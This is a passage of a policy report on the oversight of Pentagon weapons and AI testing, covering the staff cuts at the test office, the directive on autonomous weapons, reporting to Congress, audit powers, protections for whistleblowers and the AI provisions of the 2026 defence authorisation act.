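The four areas for air, naval, space and land warfare had 62 positions in May 2025 and 28 in January 2026, a fall of 55 per cent, while the oversight list shrank by only 35 per cent. If those four areas cover all the listed programmes, the number of programmes per position rose from about four to about six. It would have been about ten at the low point in June 2025, when there were 17 positions. These rough estimates leave out vacancies, military staff and secret programmes, and some of the positions are administrative.

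The end of contractor support also deprived action officers of normal access to the Pentagon's raw test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, manages that data for the office, and Hegseth's order stopped work on its contract. The gap probably lasted that long because the order allowed the office to ask for contractors again only after 60 days. During those months, action officers were trying to take over the programmes of colleagues who had left, and the records would have been their quickest way to learn what those colleagues knew.

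The office also lost secure workspace, which matters most for classified programmes. Action officers who share one secure room have to take turns using it. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to provide more secure space, and whether the Pentagon needs its own test-data store.

The order also abolished the senior executive positions held by the deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals when dealing with the services. Action officers took on the deputy roles in addition to their existing jobs. Rank can matter as much as headcount. Analysts found the A-12 programme's overrun in 1989, but their superiors set the warnings aside. A test office with lower-ranking staff might find faults just as often but have more trouble getting anyone to act on them. The director told GAO that he was working to turn the deputy roles into senior supervisory positions, though at a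 lower grade than before.

### From 265 programmes to 173

The list had held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024. It fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. (Breaking Defense treated 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's yearly figures show that it is the number after them. POGO, a watchdog group, gives 251 and 152, perhaps because it used lists from other dates.)

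GAO found that some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, some because they had been cancelled or merged with others, and some because the office had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The last reason is the most worrying, because an office that has just lost most of its staff has an obvious motive to find oversight unnecessary. Cancelled programmes don't need testing, and a merger can shorten the list without removing any equipment from oversight.

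The number in that last group matters more than the total of 92. The two members of Congress quoted GAO's findings page by page in their letter, but they still had to ask Hegseth what part the staff cuts had played. They also asked whether the armed services or the defence industry had helped choose which programmes to drop.

### The Pentagon's case for the cuts

Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, which slowed the delivery of weapons. His point about duplication is reasonable, because each armed service has its own independent test agency. A small headquarters staff might oversee programmes well if it concentrated on those the law requires it to cover. GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

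In November 2025 he made a broader argument: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that fewer soldiers would face an enemy without the equipment they need. That trade is sensible if the failures are found before the equipment reaches a unit, but a fault that nobody finds until a battle adds to the operational risk he wanted to reduce.

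The order projected savings of more than $300 million a year. Salaries can account for only a small part of that. Even at $300,000 for each position, a generous allowance for pay and overheads, removing 96 positions would save about $29 million. The rest has to come from contractors and other work, so counts of civil servants may understate how much analysis the office lost. The projected saving is about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon proposed to spend in 2027, and a single bad purchase could cost as much.

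The Pentagon has not published the internal study behind the order. Congress gave the office 60 days to report how the reorganisation had affected testing, and as of May 2026 the office had missed that deadline. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, lawmakers also required the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. In June the office was still analysing its workload.

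Carroll Quade, who ran the office for most of the year after the order, defended the new approach in more technical terms in the office's annual report. He wanted to combine tests by contractors, buying offices and operational testers, and to build diagnostic tools into software so that testers could spot faults early. Much of this is good advice for AI. In December 2025 GAO had also urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and to test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one.

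But Quade also wrote that testers might need to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between those three kinds of testing. The National Academies' 2023 proposals involved the same trade-off. If operational testers rely more on a contractor's results, they need to know which tests it ran, which it repeated and which it left out. The office had just lost much of the time and specialist knowledge needed to check this.

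The public record contains too little evidence to show whether the reorganisation has made any particular weapon or program worse. GAO found a higher risk of "undocumented shortfalls" but did not identify a faulty system that reached troops because of the cuts, and supporters of the reorganisation can fairly point out that a risk is not a failure. However, only a year has passed, and a weapon can take longer than that to go from its last test to regular use. If the critics are right, the cuts would also have reduced the evidence of problems, because the people who left are the ones who document shortfalls.

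### The annual reports leave the website

On 30 July 2026 the office's new director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), readers now need a Common Access Card, the identity card that the Pentagon issues after a background check. The reports and GAO's yearly assessment had been the public's two main sources on how major weapons were doing.

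The Pentagon said it removed the reports because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real concern. One report may mention that a radar struggles in heavy rain and another that its spare parts arrive late, and a program that reads 25 years of reports will connect such facts faster than a person could. The argument is much stronger for future reports than for old ones, which foreign intelligence services have had years to copy. Officials also removed the reports briefly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

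POGO (2026) found that on 17 August the old reports were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew their exact addresses, although the office had taken down the links. POGO, a private group, then posted its own copies, and the public has to rely on these to read the reports. At the end of August the official collection was still behind the card requirement.

Critics argue that the restriction breaks the law. One statute requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of each annual report that needs no limits on distribution. Another requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. Given this wording, the office probably could not legally restrict its next report to cardholders. It is less clear whether the law requires the Pentagon to keep a report from 2003 on its website indefinitely.

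Special access programmes had no public entries, so the cuts don't change what the public can learn about them directly. But the cuts do remove a useful comparison, because readers who knew how often open programmes failed their operational tests could guess how often secret ones might. The comparison was already poor for AI, because the reports contained so little about it.

### The responsible-AI office

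The test office judges whether a finished system works. The Responsible AI Division, part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, is supposed to help programme teams build AI responsibly from the start. It writes guidance, runs training and keeps a set of voluntary checklists, but it cannot stop a programme.

GAO published an audit of this work on 14 October 2026. By February the division had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council of staff from across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Officials in four parts of the department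 told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with.

The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, out of more than 300. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps to apply the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service.

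GAO selected the ten projects, so the results can't be generalized to the other 300. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, and a team that has identified a risk may be in better shape than one that has not looked for any. The three "don't know" answers are more troubling because, without monitoring, users may not notice when a model loses accuracy. The tenets encourage monitoring but do not require it, since they come from a 2021 memo, which the director of the audit pointed out is not a formal instruction.

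Some of these problems are older than the present administration. The Pentagon formed its AI office in 2022 by merging four organisations. More than two years later, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the directive setting out the office's powers, due in June 2022, was still a draft. Other parts of the department were unsure what it was responsible for.

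In 2025 the Pentagon moved the AI office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. AI officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the division's vacancies while the resulting restructuring continued. The Pentagon nevertheless agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the division's staffing needs, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026). It also agreed to give the responsible AI council a charter that sets out its members' duties and how often it meets.

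MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* describes a January 2026 order that made Michael the department's only chief technology officer and grouped the AI office with the centre that manages its test facilities. He also supervises developmental testing, so he can now settle a dispute between a project team that wants to field a model and testers who want another month. That could help testing, but it adds to the conflict of duties that the waiver board creates for him. The test office reports to Hegseth, and separately to Congress, so it remains the main Pentagon office outside Michael's control that reviews finished AI systems.

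## The US directive on autonomous weapons

The law requires the test office to examine only major programmes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) separately covers weapons that choose their own targets, whatever they cost. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. The directive replaced a 2012 version, but Breaking Defense reported that it put no major new limits on development. It is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

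The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own.

### Which weapons it covers

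The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to destroy three tanks on the operator's screen is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of that model is autonomous, even if the operator has a stop button.

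The table applies these definitions to the launcher detector from the earlier example and to two other systems.

| Use of the software | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| It marks launchers on video for an analyst | Not a weapon system | Directive does not apply |
| An operator picks one launcher and a missile homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | None |
| A drone searches an area and attacks any launcher it finds | Autonomous | Before development and before fielding |
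| The same drone, with an operator who can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Before development and before fielding |
| A supervised gun at a staffed base shoots down incoming drones | Operator-supervised autonomous, for local defence | None |
| A device jams enemy equipment without human direction | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor kinetic | None |

Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles, or uncrewed ones on operations, are also exempt from senior review. All the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so a weapon that selects people as targets needs approval even if it only guards a perimeter. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

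The directive excludes some technology, including mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

### A drone that picks its own targets

Suppose the Air Force installs the launcher detector in a small attack drone. An operator marks a 20-by-20-kilometre square on the map and launches the drone. It searches for up to half an hour and dives into the first vehicle that its software classifies as a launcher. The operator has chosen a type of target and an area but no particular vehicle, so the weapon is autonomous. It attacks instead of defending, so no exemption applies.

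The Air Force must get approval for the drone from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. They check that the design allows for human judgment, limits attacks to the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. They also check the protections against failure and tampering, the test plans, a preliminary legal review, and plans to follow the Pentagon's principles for AI.

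For this drone, they might ask what happens if it finds a launcher just as it reaches the edge of the square. The directive requires a weapon that can't finish an attack within its limits to break off or request input from the operator. If an enemy is jamming the radio link, the drone can't reach the operator, so it has to be able to break off by itself.

This review can come fairly late. In a smaller programme, formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, so the contractor may already have built and flown a prototype.

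The next stage is verification, which checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. The directive also requires realistic developmental and operational testing against an enemy who adapts, along with repeated cyber tests and a search for unexpected behaviour. For the drone, testers would use camouflaged launchers, cranes, decoys and false location signals. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

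These duties apply to every purchasing route, including the middle tier, and to programmes the test office doesn't oversee, so the directive is broader in this respect than the statute on operational testing. But if the drone isn't on the test office's list, the Air Force will largely be checking its own work until the senior officials see the results.

The directive sets no pass mark. Tests have to provide "sufficient confidence", and minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. As with the language models, testers would need about 300 trials without an error to show that the drone picks the wrong target less than 1 per cent of the time. If each drone cost $100,000 and every trial ended in a real impact, the testers would destroy $30 million worth of drones. They would probably rely on recorded video, simulation and flights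 broken off before impact, plus a few live attacks. The senior officials would then have to judge how well those substitutes represent combat.

For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary on the panel, and the three officials check results instead of plans. The Air Force has to show that trained operators understand the drone, that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. "Fielding" includes giving troops a prototype for real operations, so the Air Force can't avoid this review by calling the drone an experiment.

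If the contractor retrains the drone for snow, the Air Force has to test it again. The drone needs new senior reviews only if the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive doesn't define that phrase. Comparing the weights of the old and new versions explains little, so the best way to judge the difference is probably to compare how they perform on the same tests.

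### Who decides that a weapon needs review

A programme office has an incentive to call its weapon semi-autonomous, because that label could exempt the weapon from two senior reviews. The directive calls for a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, but Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it was unclear who makes that decision. A working group advises on whether a weapon is exempt when a military service asks.

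The working group also supports the senior officials during reviews. Its members include staff from the test office and the general counsel's office, who have less stake in a programme than the people buying the weapon. All its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so it cannot include a university scientist, even one with a clearance.

The directive doesn't exempt secret programmes, so a drone in a special access programme needs the same approvals. The officials who grant them and their advisers would need to be on the programme's access list, and a short list could leave them dependent on its engineers for technical advice. How often this happens is not public.

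Emil Michael's conflict of duties extends to the first review because, as under secretary for research and engineering, he is one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. He has no vote in the later review before fielding.

### Why targeting software falls outside

The directive does not cover the launcher detector if it only marks vehicles for an analyst, because it is then decision-support software and not a weapon. The same model, with the same weights, comes under the directive once the Air Force builds it into an armed drone.

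The exclusion makes sense for a program that orders fuel but is harder to defend for one that proposes targets. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew to a target that people had approved, so they would not have needed senior review as autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon treats Maven as a separate information system, Maven would not have needed that review either. The outdated record could therefore pass through the software to the missiles without triggering senior review under the directive.

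CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain, from combining sensor data to deciding what to strike, as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could bring maps, databases and message services under weapons rules. A narrower rule could cover only software that ranks or recommends targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions.

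Other Pentagon guidance is moving towards autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That assurance is stricter than the 2023 directive, which allows autonomous weapons.

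### Waivers and legal review

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for an urgent military need if the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries requests it. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers only the section on senior review and the matching policy paragraph, so testing and legal review are still required. However, it removes the senior officials' check that both were done properly.

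In the legal review, lawyers decide whether the law permits the weapon at all. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The lawyers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a military target and limit its effects.

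Legal reviewers would need the drone's test results, because a weapon that can't distinguish launchers from buses might be indiscriminate. But the law sets no maximum error rate, so a drone could pass legal review and still be too unreliable to buy. Approving the weapon also doesn't make every attack with it lawful. Before each attack, a commander still has to consider whether there are civilians in the area.

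Legal review is especially important for counter-drone weapons because many of them defend bases and are exempt from senior review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo of 28 September 2026 called for lawyers to review these weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. It also allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected version in November, so some details may have changed. Ten days may be enough to apply familiar law to a complete file, but not to arrange new tests if the existing results look doubtful.

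The United Kingdom, which has ratified the protocol, also has a broader policy on military AI. The Ministry of Defence published the main part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, so it would apply to a targeting aid as well as an armed drone. Major defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need higher-level approval. Project teams must supply evidence on those risks, on the system's data, testing and safety, and on how people will control it. The ministry does not routinely publish the assessments of individual systems, so outsiders usually can't check how well a project followed the policy.

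### What Congress learns, and what the public knows

There is no public count of completed senior reviews and no published result. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review process created in 2012. In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to tell civil society groups whether any had. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

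The services may have built only exempt weapons, labeled borderline ones as semi-autonomous, or completed reviews in secret. Each possibility would imply something very different about the quality of oversight, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right.

Congress has given itself a better view through three laws:

- The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.
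- The act for 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The act for 2026 requires notice of each waiver within 30 days.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires each waiver notice to give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The law also added legal reviews to the annual reports. It doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the notices, and a weapon could be in use for weeks before lawmakers hear about its waiver.

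These laws require reporting to Congress, but the senior reviews themselves are required only by Pentagon policy. If the Pentagon abolished the reviews, it would have to tell Congress about the change but would then have no waivers to report. The January 2026 strategy lets Michael's board waive requirements that are not in statute. It is unclear from the public documents whether the board could set aside the directive, or whether doing so would count as a waiver "under" the directive, which the Pentagon would have to report to Congress.

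### The update due in September 2026

In June 2026, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. According to the White House text, the aim is "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum doesn't specify any changes to testing, senior review or waivers. A week after the order, the law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change American policy.

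Web and news searches on 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found neither a revised directive nor any report of one. The searches did not include the Pentagon's own list of directives, and the Pentagon posts some policies on a site closed to the public, so it may have issued an update without attracting notice. If it did, the defence committees should have received an explanation within 30 days. The 2023 version is the latest known public text, but it may no longer be in force.

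Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy could manipulate autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. The 2023 directive already requires tests against enemy countermeasures, so one way to judge an update would be to check whether it keeps that requirement and sets a standard for passing.

The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone work under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that its planners want it to have powers to buy equipment. The 2023 directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review.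 It applies to other commands mainly as users of weapons. If the new command starts buying its own weapons, the Pentagon will need to make clear who tests them and who submits them for senior review.

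## What Congress, auditors and whistleblowers can see

A skipped test is hard to spot from outside because it leaves no bad result. To show that a contractor or programme office skipped one, an outsider has to know which tests the contract or the rules required and which took place. Members of Congress, auditors, inspectors general and judges can obtain some secret records, but officials can withhold others from each of them. The contractor's engineers may already know about a missing test, but they have to find someone they can lawfully tell.

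### Special access programmes and Congress

Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code contains the main rules on what Congress learns. The Pentagon must report to the "defense committees", meaning the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber and each Appropriations committee's defence subcommittee.

| What the Pentagon must send | When | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Report on all special access programmes in the budget | By 1 March each year | The total request and, for each programme, a brief description, the major milestones, past costs and estimates of future ones |
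| Report on new special access programmes | By 1 February each year | The reason for special access, the estimated total cost, and existing programmes with similar technology or missions |
| Notice of a new programme | 30 days before it starts | Not specified |
| Notice of a change in a programme's classification | Normally 14 days before the change | The change, the reasons and any planned announcement |
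| Notice of new criteria for special access | Promptly | The reasons and the new policy |

None of these documents has to include test results, error rates or a list of unresolved security flaws. An entry for the $40 million launcher detector might record that the contractor delivered a prototype in March and the Air Force fielded it in September. Both statements could be true even if nobody had tested the software on snow. A careful reader might notice that an operational test was missing from this year's report, but only if the Pentagon had listed it as a milestone in last year's.

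It is also unclear whether the Pentagon still has to send the two annual reports. A note in the U.S. Code lists both among the reports that a 2016 law ended on 31 December 2021. Congress may have restored them since, and the Code's *Special access programs* section still contained the requirement on 12 August 2026. The note does not affect the 30-day notice.

The Secretary of Defense can omit information from the annual reports and from notices about classification if he decides, case by case, that including it would harm national security. He must give the omitted information and his reasons to the chairman and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Programmes treated this way are called waived programmes. Counting the subcommittees separately, at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress would learn about a waived programme by this route. The full committees still get reports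 on other programmes that the Pentagon hides from the public.

The waiver does not cover the 30-day notice, so on a plain reading the full committees should hear about every new special access programme before it starts, even one the Secretary later waives. But since the law does not specify what the notice must contain, a code name and one vague sentence might be enough.

Congress also requires similar reports, under Section 119a, on programmes that use "alternative compensatory control measures", another way of limiting classified information to named people. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Director of National Intelligence may cut off access to classified programmes that the committees could see when the authorisation act for 2022 became law.

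Access is of limited use without people who can interpret the files. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and staff must also be on a special access programme's list. There is no reliable public count of how many staff are on those lists, or of how many could judge a machine-learning test. Congress closed its technology research office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, and now gets much of its technical advice from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service. Section 119 does not mention staff in connection with waived programmes, so a committee chairman might have to judge a technical file without an adviser who could explain it.

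If the $89.5 billion requested for classified purchasing and research in 2027 were divided into programmes of $500 million each, there would be about 180 of them. Ten cleared staff, each working 200 days a year on nothing else, would have roughly 11 working days between them to review each programme. A specialist could check a good deal of one model's testing in that time, but these staff also have to examine costs, schedules and whether the programme is needed.

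Lawmakers can ask the Pentagon for more information than the law requires it to send. They can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and withhold money, as the 2026 authorisation bill did with half of NGC2's development funds. These powers are strong once somebody suspects a problem, but a committee that has never heard of a required winter test is unlikely to ask for its results.

### What GAO can demand

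GAO can examine a programme much more closely. Federal law entitles it to agencies' records about their activities and spending, including classified records if its auditors have the necessary clearances. If an agency refuses, the head of GAO can make a formal demand, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue.

GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. This exception could cover a program like SKYNET but normally would not cover an Air Force launcher detector. For some other records, the president or the White House budget director can block a lawsuit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. GAO has rarely sued, and its best-known suit, over the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, failed in 2002.

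GAO's usual method works well for finding skipped tests, because its auditors often start with a written requirement and check whether officials met it. With the detector's contract and test records, they could probably find a missing winter test within days. If the contract did not require one, they would have much less to check the records against, because the Pentagon's 2024 framework for testing AI was only guidance. The auditors could still call the testing inadequate, but the programme office could reply that it had broken no rule.

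GAO is unlikely to examine any particular system. Its study of AI purchases covered only four of more than 200 military AI activities. GAO mainly does work that Congress requests or requires by law, so it is most likely to examine what lawmakers already have questions about. It also can only recommend changes. In its June 2026 audit of the test office, for example, GAO described the effects of the staff cuts but could not reverse them.

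### When the Secretary can stop an audit

The Pentagon's office of inspector general sits inside the department but is legally independent of the programme offices it audits. It can choose its own subjects without waiting for a request from Congress. *Chapter 4* of the U.S. Code, which covers inspectors general across the government, normally bars the head of a department from preventing an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit.

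The Secretary of Defense has an exception to that rule, in section 408 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. He has authority over any audit or investigation that requires information on:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence or counterintelligence
- other units' criminal investigations related to national security
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

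The last category is broad enough to include the known weaknesses of a secret detector. The Secretary can stop the audit, deny access to the information or block a subpoena if he decides this is necessary to preserve national security interests. This power was still in the U.S. Code on 23 July 2026.

The Secretary cannot stop an audit without telling Congress. The inspector general has 30 days to report the intervention to the committees responsible for the armed services, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to explain his reasons. The law does not require either of them to publish anything. If the Secretary stopped an audit on 1 March, the committees might have to wait until 30 April for his explanation. By then, a contractor that updated its model every two weeks could have released four new versions.

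The reporting rule also misses audits that an inspector general decides not to attempt. The Secretary's power to prohibit an audit applies once the inspector general has decided to carry it out. An inspector general who expects a refusal may choose an easier subject, and Congress would receive no report because the Secretary had not intervened. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

When the Secretary does not intervene, the office can subpoena documents, and testimony from people who are not federal employees, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice. It could therefore question a former contractor engineer under oath about a missing test, even if the company preferred her to stay silent. Its 1991 review of the A-12 and its 2024 evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office show that it can examine both secret aircraft and AI management.

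President Trump put the office's independence under pressure in January 2025, when he dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. He did not give Congress his reasons 30 days beforehand, as the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate Storch and the others who had sued, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again. Storch's successor can still criticise a programme the administration favours, but he would know that the notice rule did not protect Storch's job.

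That same month, Hegseth promised to overhaul the Pentagon's complaint system and end "frivolous" and anonymous complaints. He argued that people had used investigations to attack good leaders. False complaints can damage careers, but an engineer who reports a skipped test on a small programme has good reason to stay anonymous. Federal law still forbids the inspector general from revealing an employee's identity without consent, unless disclosure becomes unavoidable during an investigation.

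### Contractor employees

Suppose an engineer at the detector company discovers that her managers never ran a winter test the contract required. Section 4701 of Title 10 protects her if she reports it to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, a Pentagon official who oversees the contract, the inspector general, GAO, or a member of Congress. If the information is classified, the person she tells must also be authorized to receive it. The inspector general's hotline is often the most practical choice because it can take classified complaints over secure networks. The law does not protect her if she gives classified test results to a journalist.

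A whistleblower needs a reasonable belief, not proof, that her information is evidence of wrongdoing such as gross mismanagement of the contract, a breach of a law or regulation related to it, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Skipping a required test and claiming payment for it would probably qualify, but skipping a test that the Pentagon only recommended might not, unless she could explain the danger it created.

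If the company fires her, she has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The Pentagon can then order the company to rehire her and pay her lost wages. If the Pentagon refuses to help, or does not decide within 210 days, she can sue in a federal court. She may go seven months without a salary before she can sue, and her case may depend on classified records that her lawyer is not allowed to read.

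Whistleblowers in intelligence work have weaker protection, because section 4701 does not apply to the intelligence agencies. These agencies' employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem in an intelligence activity, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. Since 2018 a separate law has banned reprisals against contractor employees who make lawful disclosures, but the executive branch enforces the ban, and these employees generally cannot take their cases to court. An engineer who works on Maven's image models for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency may therefore have less protection than one who builds a similar detector for the Air Force.

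In a secret programme, officials can also punish the engineer by revoking her clearance or taking her off the access list, so that she can no longer do her job. Revoking a clearance as a reprisal is illegal, but courts have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. The company may also be able to work out who reported the missing test, because the access list is short and perhaps only five people knew about it.

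The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, gives her a financial reason to take the risk. She can sue the company on the government's behalf if it claimed payment for a test it had not run. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss, and she usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery. If a court counted the detector's full $40 million price as the loss, the company would owe $120 million and her share would be $18 million to $36 million. The Act therefore raises both the chance of discovery and the penalty in the formula for the A-12 contractors. But the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss the case over her objection, and if the programme is secret it may argue that a trial would reveal too much.

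### Courts and freedom-of-information requests

Judges can order the government to produce documents, but only after somebody with a legal claim sues. The family of a person killed by mistake seldom knows which software contributed to the strike, let alone which test the contractor skipped. Even Ahmad Zaidan, who could cite leaked slides, lost his case before any court examined SKYNET's accuracy. In cases that get further, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did in Bilal Abdul Kareem's.

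Soldiers hurt by faulty equipment face another obstacle when they sue its maker, because in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many claims over design defects. To use this defence, a company must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the company warned the government of any dangers that only the company knew about. The rule gives contractors a reason to report bad test results to the government, but much less reason to run tests that might produce them.

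The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. A request for the detector's test report would probably fail because the report was properly classified. The agency could also withhold the contractor's trade secrets, or refuse to confirm that it had the report. A judge can read disputed documents in private, but usually defers to officials on whether disclosure would harm national security. The act generally does not cover test data held only on the contractor's computers, because it applies to the government's own records.

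Requests work better for unclassified contracts, as The Intercept found with the OpenAI document. A contract can show which tests the Pentagon required, but not whether anyone ran them.

### AI testing in the 2026 authorisation act

Congress sets rules for the Pentagon through a defence authorisation act, which it passes almost every year. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for 2026. Many are meant to speed up the use of AI, while others require the Pentagon to write standards for it.

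The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes several provisions that affect testing. Section 1533 requires a team from across the Pentagon to write a common method for assessing AI models, including performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. Section 1534 sets up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where people can train and try out AI. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to develop test standards for common uses of AI and covers the use of publicly available models on classified networks.

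Section 1507 has the most direct effect on oversight. It forbids the Secretary to eliminate certain cyber assessment teams that support operational testing unless he first gives Congress a specified certification. These include red teams, which attack a system as an enemy would. The Pentagon's waiver board cannot set this requirement aside because it is set by statute.

Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI systems, covering threats such as poisoned training data, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, an unreviewed machine-written summary, a report on these threats was due by 31 August 2026. A good policy would give auditors a firmer standard to check against. But the act also sets binding deadlines for security officials who approve cloud software,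 so they may have less time to investigate an odd result.

The common method in section 1533 could make skipped tests much easier to spot, because auditors would know what the Pentagon expected of every model. The method's value depends on whether the tests are compulsory and whether anyone outside the programme sees the results. The team is made up of Pentagon staff, so it does not by itself provide outside scrutiny.

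### The unfinished bill for 2027

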